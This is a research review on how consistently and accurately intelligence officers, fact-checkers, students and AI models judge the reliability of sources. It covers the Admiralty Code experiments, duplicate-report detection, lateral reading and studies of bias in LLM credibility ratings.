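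Some AI models treat copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the reports provided. Phi4, a fairly small model, accepted 21 percent of the claims after one report and 90 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one agency story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that Google has since replaced, accepted 64 percent after one report and 76 percent after three copies, but none when the copies came with the note.

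Gemini also rejected all the true claims that came with the note, so the result is not clearly an improvement. Three reprints should count as one report, but Gemini gave them less weight than a single report. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) likewise found that telling a model how to count evidence can weaken its response to reports that aren't copies.

*LaunderBench* (2026) includes ten real cases in which a false claim began as an unsourced Wikipedia edit and was then repeated by other sites. One claim was that Amelia Bedelia, the housekeeper in a children's book series, originated in Cameroon. In six cases, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had repeated its own claim. When given the pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, accepted seven of the ten, and Claude Opus accepted one. With a page explaining where each claim came from, GPT-4o-mini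 accepted one and Claude Opus accepted none. But when GPT-4o-mini was given the original unsourced edit instead of the explanation, it still accepted seven, treating the edit as another source that agreed.

Genuine documents can also share an origin without being copies of one another. One clinical trial may produce several papers, each with its own results. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link such papers and treat them as one trial, while keeping the useful information from each. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AI models that check medical claims give too much weight to several papers from the same trial.

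AI rewriting makes copies harder to find. Metales and colleagues had three models reword 200 articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The program that compared five-word strings had caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints, but it caught none of these. The researchers then measured what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in the later article were missing from the earlier one, since independent reporting usually adds some. When they flagged articles in which fewer than 40 percent of these details were new, they caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But this test caught just 17 percent of ordinary articles that shared a source, because journalists who rework a press release usually add details.

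None of these tests can detect sources that coordinate without copying, such as pages planted to make a claim look well supported. AI models can also make the same mistake without any coordination. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three AI agents that share a model family or a collection of documents may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest. It also found that a model is more likely to adopt another system's error if it already finds the error plausible. An AI rater may therefore accept a false claim on an AI-written page because both models learned the same misconception.

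## How consistently and accurately people judge sources

Bayes' rule and copy detection both depend on somebody's judgment of how good a source is. If two careful people grade the same website differently, every calculation based on their grades will be affected. The person who assigns a grade may choose the wrong letter or number, and the person who reads it may misinterpret a correct one. Experiments on the Admiralty Code cover both errors but provide more evidence about readers.

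### Assigning grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined the grades that officers gave to reports during a US Army field exercise. According to Samet, who summarized their results, more than half of the reports had no grades at all. Of the grades that officers did give, 87 percent paired a letter with the number at the same position on its scale (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 made up 74 percent, and A1 another 6 percent.

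Some matching is natural, and the exercise may have contained many reports that deserved a B2. But the definitions give no reason for so close a match. The helmet warning, for example, was rated F1. Irwin and Mandel suspect that officers like B2 because it is easy to defend and lets them recommend a report without sounding overconfident.

When grades are this uniform, officers can look consistent even if they aren't paying attention. Two officers who never read the reports and each wrote B2 on a random 74 percent of them would both write B2 on about 55 percent (0.74 × 0.74), so they would agree at least that often. An agreement rate therefore means little without knowing how often the raters would agree by chance.

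The letter for a source's reliability may also influence the number for the information's credibility more than the reverse. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite a 1978 study by Miron, Patten and Halpin in which officers seemed to use reliability as a clue to credibility, but not the other way around. This habit leads a reader to count their trust in the source twice.

In a follow-up to the field exercise, Baker and Mace compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with those the school considered correct. The officers differed from the school about 15 percent of the time on the letter and 49 percent of the time on the number. They got both right on somewhere between 36 and 51 percent of reports, depending on how often they got both wrong.

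Rating the information is probably harder than rating the source, because the officer has to compare the report with everything else on the subject, while a source's record may take a minute to look up. Officers don't seem to notice this. When Samet asked 37 of them which was easier to rate, 18 chose the source and 19 the information.

Baker and Mace also gave officers a flow diagram that replaced the overall judgment with a series of simple questions leading to a grade, but it didn't help. A diagram can make sure an officer considers whether other sources confirm a report, but the officer still has to find those sources and decide whether they are independent.

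The school's answers were themselves judgments, so these figures measure how well officers had learned the school's way of grading. They don't show how often a report marked "probably true" turned out to be true.

### Reading grades

Samet tested the other half of the process with 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course, who did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. Another twelve captains attended both sessions, but he excluded them because some of their answers were incoherent. His results therefore describe the more careful three-quarters of the group, and a typical group of readers might do worse.

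Before they reviewed the manual, the captains could recall only 64 percent of the words missing from its labels for the scales. Those who had used the scales before recalled 71 percent, and the rest recalled 55 percent.

The captains disagreed widely about what the labels meant. Told only that a source was "not usually reliable", one captain put the chance that its report was true at 0.15 and another at 0.70. Answers ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". Each captain's own figures stayed fairly steady from one session to the next, so asking the same captain again would not have revealed the disagreement.

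Samet next tested whether readers treat the two grades as separate. He asked the captains to imagine that a computer fault had deleted one grade from a report, and to estimate the chance of each possible value from the remaining grade. Ten captains, about a quarter, answered as if the letter gave no information about the number. The other 27 expected the grades to match, so that a C most likely came with a 3. 24 of the 37 said they could not judge the two separately when grading a report themselves.

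The captains gave the letter less weight than the number, which is reasonable for a reader who expects the number to reflect the letter already. Each step down the number scale lowered their estimate of a report's truth by about 15 percentage points on average, and each step down the letter scale lowered it by about 7. They gave an E1 roughly a 75 percent chance of being true and an A5 only about 38 percent. Of the 37 captains, 35 would have chosen the number if they could have only one grade. The number was also the grade that Baker and Mace's officers most often got wrong.

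### Why agreement on rankings matters

Training on comparisons doesn't require raters to agree about probabilities. The reward model learns from which answer a rater preferred, so two people who rank the answers in the same order give it the same information. A captain who takes C to mean a probability of 0.4 and D to mean 0.15 will make the same choice between them as a captain who takes them to mean 0.8 and 0.7.

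The captains agreed much more closely on rankings. Samet had each of them give a probability for all 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5, then compared the rankings for every pair of captains. The correlation averaged 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, and was 0.46 for the least similar pair. An earlier army-funded study by Meeland and Rhyne also found that collectors, analysts and users of intelligence agreed closely on how much confidence one grade deserved relative to another.

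Much of this agreement comes from easy cases. The 25 grades make 300 pairs. In 200 of them, one grade is better on one scale and at least as good on the other (B2 against C2 or C4, for example), so anybody who understands the scales will rank them the same way. In the other 100, one grade has the better letter and the other has the better number, as with A4 and D3.

Two imaginary captains illustrate the problem. The first ranks reports by the number and uses the letter only to break ties. The second counts A as 1, B as 2 and so on, adds the letter to the number, prefers the lower total and breaks ties by the number. The first captain chooses the D3 over the A4, while the second chooses the A4 because its total is 5 and the D3's is 7. Their rankings have a correlation of 0.89, the same as the real captains' average. They agree on 265 of the 300 pairs, but on only 65 of the 100 difficult ones.

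Samet used these 100 difficult pairs to ask the captains which camp the enemy would attack. They chose the report with the better number 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second. Their choices were also less consistent than their steady probabilities suggest. Kelly and colleagues note that in a third of cases, a captain either contradicted the probabilities he had given the two reports or chose between reports he had rated equally.

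Raters will find it hard to compare two web answers when one cites an excellent publisher for a surprising claim and the other cites an unknown site for a well-supported one. If most comparisons are easy, raters can have a high overall agreement rate and still disagree about these pairs. Developers could check for this by reporting agreement on the hard pairs separately.

### Do conflicting grades make readers less consistent?

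An A5 seems harder to interpret than an A1 because the reader has to decide how much weight to give a good source when its claim is improbable. A reader who decides afresh each time might well give different answers. Mandel and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking small groups of intelligence analysts to judge how likely information with various grades was to be accurate. When the analysts judged the same grades again, their answers seemed more consistent for matching grades such as A1 and E5 than for conflicting ones such as A5 and E1.

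Kelly and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, repeated the test with 74 Canadian and British analysts and then with 175 people from the general public. Each participant saw six grades with no report attached and rated information with those grades on sliders from 0 to 100. Later in the same session, they rated again how accurate and informative the information was and how likely they would be to use it.

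In the new study, Kelly and colleagues traced the earlier result to how Mandel and colleagues had measured error. That measure tended to give lower errors to judgments near the ends of the scale, where fully matched grades such as A1 and E5 produce judgments. Kelly and colleagues replaced it with one that slightly penalizes extreme judgments. By the new measure, the analysts were most consistent on moderately matched grades, such as A3 and C1, and least consistent on fully matched ones, with conflicting grades in between. The public was also most consistent on moderately matched grades, but the difference from fully matched grades was too small to rule out chance.

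Reanalyzing the 2023 data with the new measure gave the same order, with average errors of 0.20 for moderately matched grades, 0.23 for conflicting ones and 0.30 for fully matched ones. But the measure penalizes extreme judgments, which could itself raise the errors for A1 and E5. A fairer test compares grades that people place near the middle of the scale, such as the fully matched C3 and the conflicting A5 and E1. In the 2023 data, the error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues consider the question open. A developer therefore has no good reason yet to discard judgments of conflicting grades as unusually noisy, and those grades are often the most informative.

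People were retested within the same session, so they may have remembered some of their first answers. A two-week gap, as in Samet's experiment, would make the test stricter.

The wording of the question also affected the ratings. When participants rated how accurate, informative or usable the information was, the letter and the number had about equal influence, although analysts rated E1 a little more accurate than A5. When they rated how trustworthy the information was, the letter usually had more influence, even though the question was about the information and not its source. A developer who asks raters about "accuracy" may therefore get a different ranking of the same pages than one who asks about "trustworthiness".

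Samet's captains, by contrast, gave the number about twice the weight of the letter. The difference may be because his questions involved a concrete report that the enemy would attack a camp, whereas Kelly and colleagues showed only grades. We can't tell from either experiment which weighting leads to correct conclusions more often, since the reports were imaginary.

### Training raters and averaging their scores

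People might judge sources more consistently with detailed criteria and some practice. The best evidence comes from the standards for US intelligence reports. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a directive, ICD 203, with nine standards for good analysis. The first requires a report to describe the quality and credibility of its sources properly. Others cover uncertainty, alternative explanations and logic. Evaluators score reports on each standard with a detailed rubric, usually from 0 for "poor" to 3 for "excellent".

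Evaluating a report resembles rating a web answer, since both require judging how well a writer has used sources. It differs from grading a source, because an evaluator can give full marks to a report that relies on a terrible source, provided the report says the source is terrible.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) describes two experiments in which postgraduate students with no experience of intelligence work scored reports. The reports answered invented reasoning problems that contained all the necessary information. In the first experiment, 41 students studied a slightly simplified rubric for about half an hour and then scored 27 reports, with three students scoring each one. In the second, 36 other students spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on scores for a practice report, then scored 13 reports on their own.

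The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares how much scores differ between reports with how much raters differ over the same report. A value of 1 means raters agree perfectly, and a value near 0 means their scores hardly distinguish one report from another. The intraclass correlation for the average of three raters was 0.29 without the practice session and 0.61 with it. The correlation between the students' scores and those of more experienced judges also rose from 0.29 to 0.61. On the 13 reports used in both experiments, the typical gap between two raters fell from 5.6 to 4.1 points out of a possible 24.

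These gains are promising but uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the trained raters' 0.61 runs from −0.10 to 0.89, so the result is compatible with no agreement. The design also favored improvement in two ways. First, the researchers chose the 13 reports because raters had disagreed most about them in the first experiment. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so a second group would likely have agreed more even without practice. Second, the students who scored the same report had practiced in the same group, so they may have learned an interpretation of the rubric that other groups didn't share.

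With practice, raters came to agree more about how well a report expressed uncertainty and considered alternatives, but they still disagreed substantially about its logic, the accuracy of its judgments and how well it described its sources. Marcoci and colleagues also found that practice made a negligible difference to the reliability of a rater working alone, and concluded that no assessment should come from a single evaluator.

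A larger experiment by the same project supports that advice. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays trained together for two hours, then spent four days scoring the same 64 reports. The intraclass correlation for a single person's scores was only 0.37, but averaging the scores of several people raised it considerably.

A standard formula predicts the gain. If one rater has reliability R, the average of k raters has reliability

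kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated, so one person's harshness tends to cancel another's generosity. The table compares the formula's predictions with the experiment's results.

| Raters averaged | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Adding a second and third rater helps much more than adding a fourteenth and fifteenth. Fixing the rubric can also reduce the number of raters needed. When the researchers dropped the standard on charts and other visual material, which people interpreted very differently, three raters reached 0.76, almost as high as six raters with the full rubric.

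Averaging can't remove an error that all the raters share. In the earlier example, where a polished page fools every rater in a fifth of all comparisons, a single rater is right 63 percent of the time. A majority of three raises this to 71 percent, but even a majority of a thousand can't get above 80 percent. Two panels of that size would reach the same verdict almost every time, including in the fifth of comparisons that both get wrong.

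### The box-ticking objection

van Gelder, who worked on the same project, doubts that the US rubric always measures quality. In interviews after the larger experiment, raters said that it encouraged them to tick boxes. One standard, for example, asks whether a report properly distinguishes information from assumptions. To answer this, a rater has to work out what the report assumes, which can be hard. A tired rater may just look for a heading marked "Assumptions", and will then be "rewarding form rather than substance".

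Box-ticking can make raters more consistent, because people agree more easily on whether a heading exists than on whether the list under it is complete. If agreement rises after training, raters may have learned to judge reasoning in the same way, or to look for the same headings. In the 2018 experiments, trained raters matched experienced judges more closely, which suggests they learned at least something about quality. But those judges belonged to the research project, and their opinions aren't an independent measure of the truth.

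The experiments also did not show that reports with high scores reach more accurate conclusions, a question Marcoci and colleagues left for later research. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, identifies three ways agencies have judged their reports: whether they met the standards, whether they proved accurate and whether they made a difference to a decision-maker. He finds fault with all three. For example, a sound report can be wrong because of bad luck, and a bad report can impress a decision-maker.

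Combining the scores is also difficult. Van Gelder points out that adding them makes every standard optional, because a report with dreadful logic can make up the points elsewhere. Multiplying them could give a report zero overall just because it has no charts. A third option is to set minimum levels, so that a report counts as excellent only if its logic is excellent and everything else is at least good, but somebody has to choose those levels, and the choice affects consistency. In the 2018 experiments, one set of minimums lowered agreement among the three trained raters from 0.61 to 0.49.

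Van Gelder also argues that the rubric suits neither beginners nor experts. Its 26 pages are too few to show a beginner what good reasoning looks like, but they make an expert check many things that don't matter in the case at hand. An expert could instead look for serious faults and stop after finding one, much as professional fact-checkers do when they open an unfamiliar website.

### Historians, fact-checkers and students on the web

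In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched 45 people judge websites while thinking aloud. Ten were historians with doctorates, ten were professional fact-checkers and 25 were Stanford undergraduates. All were experienced readers and could go anywhere on the web.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from two medical organizations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for American children's doctors. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it in 2002, after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. Their names are easy to confuse, and both sites look professional. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half of the historians did. More than half of the students preferred the College.

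Another task involved minimumwage.com, which described itself as a project of a research institute. The fact-checkers soon discovered that a public relations firm ran the institute and had worked for the restaurant industry, which had an interest in keeping wages low. Many of the historians and students never found this out.

The groups differed most in where they looked. Historians and students tended to stay on the site, reading the article closely and judging it by its tone, references, logo or web address, all of which the site's owner controls. Fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to see what others said about the organization behind it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The fact-checkers also looked down the search results before choosing one, instead of clicking on the first. They reached better conclusions than the other groups in much less time.

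Langlois and Seignobos thought that a historian with enough practice would take in all the reasons for trust and distrust as a single impression. On these websites, the historians' impressions often misled them. One likely reason is that they had practiced on a different kind of document. An archive has usually established where a letter came from before a historian sees it, so the historian can start with what it says, but a website's account of its origins comes from the people who run it. The fact-checkers in effect began with external criticism, which many of the historians skipped. The old method also puts external criticism first, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the historians' habits than against their method.

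The groups were small. If the ten historians had been a random sample of their profession, five out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 19 to 81 percent. The researchers also chose sites whose owners were easy to miss, where lateral reading is especially useful. It would help less with a careless article from a well-known newspaper, because readers already know the publisher and need to judge whether the reporter got the story right.

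### Teaching people to leave the page

Students can learn some of fact-checkers' habits quickly. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) tested six 50-minute lessons on checking online sources, taught in high school government classes. Of 499 students, 271 took the lessons and 228 had their usual classes. Those who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online material. The test used live websites, so students had to apply the method, not just describe it.

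*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments in which 5,387 people judged whether posts on a simulated social media site were scientifically valid. Some saw a pop-up advising them to check other websites and look beyond the first search results. Some could earn money for correct answers. Both the pop-up and the money led more people to use fact-checkers' methods. The money made judgments more accurate overall, while the pop-up helped only when people didn't already know the source, and the two worked best together. Good instructions may therefore not be enough for contractors who earn the same amount whether or not they check a page.

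Leaving the page to search online can also make people's judgments less accurate. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge recent news articles, some of them false. Across five experiments, people who searched online were more likely to believe the false articles than those who didn't. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages.

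This doesn't contradict the work on lateral reading, because the participants were checking a story, not its publisher. There may be few reliable pages about a new falsehood, and a search for its distinctive words will mostly find sites that repeat it. A reader who takes these as confirmation has mistaken copies for independent sources. A search for the publisher's name is more likely to find pages written by others, which may describe the publisher's owners, funding and past errors. An instruction to "check other sources" could mean either search, so raters need to know which one to do first.

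## How consistently and accurately AI models judge sources

The fact-checkers judged websites well because they left the page to look up its owner. No developer can pay people to do that for every page an AI model cites, but an AI rater can grade thousands of pages in an afternoon. How well it grades them depends partly on the information it is given.

A developer can give the model as little as a domain name, such as reuters.com. The model then has to rely on what its training data contained about the site. If it also gets the page, it can examine the claims, the tone and the named authors, though the site's owner controls all of these. With a search tool, it can also find what other people say about the owner.

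### Rating lists compiled by people

Researchers usually measure an AI rater's accuracy by comparing its ratings with lists that people have compiled. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100, according to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). They consider factual accuracy, editorial standards, how a site handles corrections and whether it discloses its owner. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates an outlet's political leaning, factual reporting and credibility, which it grades as low, medium or high. The credibility grade depends on factual accuracy, bias, and the site's traffic and age, according to Loru, Nudo and colleagues in *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025).

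Both lists grade whole sites, not individual claims, so they have an equivalent of the Admiralty Code's letter but not its number. MBFC's credibility grade also combines factors that an intelligence officer would judge separately. A new site with few readers can lose marks for being new, whereas the Admiralty Code would give it an F, meaning that its reliability can't be judged. A slanted outlet can lose marks even if it gets its facts right.

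Lin and colleagues compared six sets of news source ratings, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's, and found them highly consistent. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) uses their combined list. The ratings are therefore more than one team's opinion, but the teams may all apply the same journalistic standards, and their agreement can't show that those standards are right. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, treats MBFC as one contested, English-centered standard rather than as the truth about any outlet.

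When researchers call a model's ratings accurate, they usually mean that the model agrees with one of these lists. Many readers reject that standard. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) compared MBFC's ratings of 27 American outlets with a survey of how much people trusted them. The correlation was 0.72 for Democrats, 0.77 for independents and −0.47 for Republicans, who tended to trust an outlet less if MBFC rated it higher.

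### Judging a site by its name

In the 2025 revision of their study, Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the domain names of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they didn't know it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the combined human list, and no model did better than 0.55. All nine models are now old, and current ones may do better.

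The −1 works like an F in the Admiralty Code. Within each company's family of models, the larger ones used it more often, mainly for less popular sites, while the smaller ones tended to guess more. Only 41 percent of the sites got ratings from all nine models. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that some models confused a site with another organization or rated a site they couldn't identify. Prama and Islam, in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, found the same difference between large and small models on 20 popular outlets. A developer who counted every −1 as a failure might therefore choose a model that guesses over one that leaves unknown sites ungraded.

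### What the page adds

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of these reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, had to label each site reliable or unreliable without being given a definition of "reliable".

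The models recognized 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini called 32 percent of those unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. When most sites are reliable, such mistakes make up a larger share of a model's warnings. For example, if 100 of 1,000 sites are unreliable, a model that flags 90 percent of the unreliable sites and 32 percent of the reliable ones will flag 90 unreliable sites and 288 reliable ones. About three-quarters of its warnings will be wrong.

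MBFC had also rated 916 of the sites. The models were often more than 90 percent accurate on sites that MBFC rated low or high in credibility. But of the sites it rated medium, GPT-4o mini called 75 percent unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77 percent, while Gemini divided them more evenly. A rater using a scale from A to E could have given these sites a middle grade of C.

The errors also had a political pattern. Among the sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly flagged right-leaning ones more often than others. Yang and Menczer found that seven of their nine models favored left-leaning sites, after accounting for the human ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may seem to lean left because they agree with experts, whose ratings are closer to those of left-leaning readers. This can't explain the other two results, because they measure how far the models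 departed from the experts. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models learned to associate extremist language with misinformation, and then applied that association to ordinary conservative journalism that uses some of the same words.

Seeing a site's homepage improved the models' judgments only modestly. Loru and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of sites of a given kind that a model finds with how often it is right when it names one. Gemini scored 0.78 with only the web address and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79 respectively. Much of the models' judgment may therefore have come from memory, although a model that reads a page carefully could reach the same verdict as one that remembers the site.

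### Whether the stated reasons match human criteria

Loru and colleagues asked each model for keywords that explained its verdict, and these resembled the criteria people use. The models associated reliable sites with neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, and unreliable ones with "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias". The models also listed words from the homepage that had been critical to the verdict. For unreliable sites, these often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", although a politician's name on a news site is weak evidence of the quality of its reporting.

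The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 people follow the same procedure. Each chose five of six criteria and ranked them. They then read a site's homepage and up to two of its articles, assessed it on the chosen criteria and gave a verdict. Gemini and the people nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini usually ranked transparency about ownership among its top three, while people rarely chose it and often put it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing than Gemini did.

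Gemini's priorities look more like a fact-checker's, but the procedure covered only the site's own pages. For ownership, it measured how clearly the site declared its owner and funding, so a site like minimumwage.com, which named only the research institute it belonged to, could do quite well.

Gemini and a group of non-experts judged the reliability of 27 Italian news sites. Gemini flagged every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but also many of the reliable ones. The non-experts matched NewsGuard's ratings no better than if they had guessed.

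Loru and colleagues conclude that models may be replacing verification with plausible wording, creating an illusion of knowledge they call "epistemia". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that Gemini and the participants prioritized the criteria differently. The experiment doesn't show whether either followed those priorities, and Gemini ranked the criteria before it had read any of the site's pages. The keywords a model lists also don't reveal how it reached its verdict.

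A search tool would let a model check a site's description of itself, but models can search badly. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* tested models from 2025 or earlier on political claims and concluded that even those with web search needed material that somebody had selected for them. The result may not apply to a current model that rates websites, because checking a claim is harder than looking up a publisher and search tools have improved since.

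### The same prompt, a new wording or another model

Wenzel Neves and colleagues measured how repeatable AI ratings are by asking three freely downloadable models to rate the credibility and political leaning of 47 American and German outlets. They gave each model every prompt ten times, with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, set to zero. On average, 98 percent of Mixtral's answers matched its most common answer to the same prompt, compared with 95 percent for Llama 3.3 and 87 percent for GPT-oss.

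This measure overstates how often two answers agree. If nine of ten answers are the same, it gives 90 percent, but two of the ten picked at random agree only 80 percent of the time (36 of the 45 possible pairs). A developer who grades each page once should expect the lower figure.

The researchers found little difference when they asked the model for its "opinion" of an outlet instead of asking it to "rate" the outlet, or when they translated the prompt from English into German. Other details of a prompt can matter more. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found that the order of the items and their labels changed how GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged similarity. Telling the models that the order and labels were random didn't help. Showing an AI rater each pair of answers in both orders at least reveals the effect of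 order.

The most repeatable model wasn't always the most accurate. On the credibility of German outlets, Mixtral's average ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.86, while those of GPT-oss, the least repeatable of the three models, correlated at 0.92.

These correlations, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the two countries, are much higher than Yang and Menczer's 0.50. One possible reason is that the 47 outlets were prominent enough to appear in national surveys, although Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and the accuracy of its ratings. Another is that the models had seen the ratings they were tested against during training. GPT-oss mentioned MBFC or AllSides, a site that rates outlets' political leaning, in 1.8 percent of its explanations, and Llama did so in 0.04 percent. A model can use a rating from its training data without mentioning it, so how often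 the models did this is unknown. If a model has memorized MBFC's list, comparing its ratings with that list tests its memory and doesn't show how it would judge an outlet that MBFC has never rated.

### When the source's name changes and the text doesn't

Army officers seemed to use a source's reliability as a clue to the credibility of its information. Researchers can test AI models for the same habit by changing the source named on a text without changing the text itself.

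In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models pairs of news stories that said the same thing under different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. If the models judged only the text, each outlet would win about half the time, but several models consistently favored some outlets. The larger models had stronger preferences than the smaller ones, though even the larger ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini, were small by current standards.

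The researchers also used three real articles about each of 3,855 events, one from a left-leaning, one from a centrist and one from a right-leaning outlet. Most of the models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices shifted noticeably toward the articles that now carried the favored names. Telling the models not to favor any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

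Some of the preferences were sensible. When recommending papers for a seminar, the models chose those labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time if the subject was medicine, but only 19 percent of the time if it was computer vision. This is close to giving a source a separate letter grade for each topic, which would address one of Irwin and Mandel's objections to the Admiralty Code.

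Claimed credentials had less predictable effects. Khan and colleagues replaced each outlet's name with facts such as its age or number of followers. Some models preferred sources with more followers, and others preferred those with fewer. Models also responded differently when an outlet's age was given as a founding year rather than a number of years. Only the h5-index, which measures how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers, had a consistent effect, with models preferring journals that scored higher. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements attributed sometimes to a person and sometimes to another AI model.

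Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested twelve models, including several released in 2026, as agents that searched for products, hotels and research papers. They used a second AI model to check which of the user's requirements each item met, then compared items from different sites that met the same requirements. Every model preferred some sites and avoided others. Ten of the twelve preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

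The researchers isolated the effect of a source's name by taking pairs of equally suitable items and swapping the source names shown with them. The table gives the results for four of the newest models. Each figure is how many percentage points more often a model chose an item under a preferred source's name than under an avoided one.

| Model | Products | Hotels | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
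| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.8 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |

Gemini's figure for hotels is uncertain enough that it could be due to chance, but the other eleven figures are not. The test didn't include news, where a source's reputation might matter more or less than it does for hotels.

### Whether a preference for a source is a mistake

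An AI rater can prefer good sources without being biased. Under Bayes' rule, a rater estimating whether a claim is true must consider the source's record, because that record is evidence. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable.

The publisher's name matters when a rater judges how likely a claim is to be true, but it should make no difference when the text contains the answer, such as whether a passage supports a sentence or whether a hotel has a pool. The name should also make no difference to the credibility number in the Admiralty Code, because the officer has to choose that number without using the source's record.

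Song and colleagues found that source names could outweigh facts given to the models. They looked at pairs in which one item met every requirement the other did plus one more, and counted only the cases in which a model chose one item and not the other. Models typically chose the worse item 68 percent of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. They chose it 2 percent of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19 percent of the time when they had no clear preference for either site.

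Missing information explains part of this. If a listing had no price, some models reasoned that the preferred retailer was usually cheap, a reasonable guess that should stop mattering once the price is known. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products, all five models chose the preferred retailer less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Qwen3.5-27B still chose it about 94 percent of the time.

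Telling the models that the retailer had nothing to do with the price barely changed their choices. Telling them that the retailer they avoided was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this only counters one assumption with another, and the developer has to know which way the model is biased.

Hiding the source is more direct, and the models' preferences weakened when Song and colleagues removed names and web addresses. They had also hidden this information from the AI model that checked the requirements. That model agreed with human judges about as well as two people agreed with each other. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. The scores were 0.65 to 0.75 between the model and human judges and 0.67 to 0.72 between two people. A developer could separate the two Admiralty grades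 in the same way, by having one model grade the source without seeing the claim and another grade the claim without seeing the source.

Models can acquire these preferences even if nobody rewards them for favoring a source. Song and colleagues invented some retailers and trained three small models to pick the better of two products, rewarding only that choice. In 80 percent of the training pairs, the better product carried a particular retailer's name, and the models learned to use the name as a shortcut. After training, they chose that retailer 70 to 75 percent of the time when both products were equally good, up from about half.

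A label may change a model's ratings without changing what the model does with the information. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated a text slightly higher when its label named their own source instead of another. But when a text could correct a wrong answer, the models corrected the answer every time, whatever the text's label. Because they never failed, the test could not show a difference between labels, though harder corrections might.

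### Why models agree with each other

Yang and Menczer's nine models came from three competing companies, yet the average correlation between two models' ratings was 0.79, compared with only 0.50 between a model's ratings and the human list. If the models shared only what each had in common with the human list, the correlation between two of them would be about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, so the rest of their agreement must come from something else.

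Yang and Menczer think the likely cause is training data. Each model seems to summarize what its training data contained about a site, and the companies collect much of the same text from the web. If so, the models resemble websites that copied from one original. Khan and colleagues suggest the same reason for their finding that models with strong preferences tend to favor the same sources.

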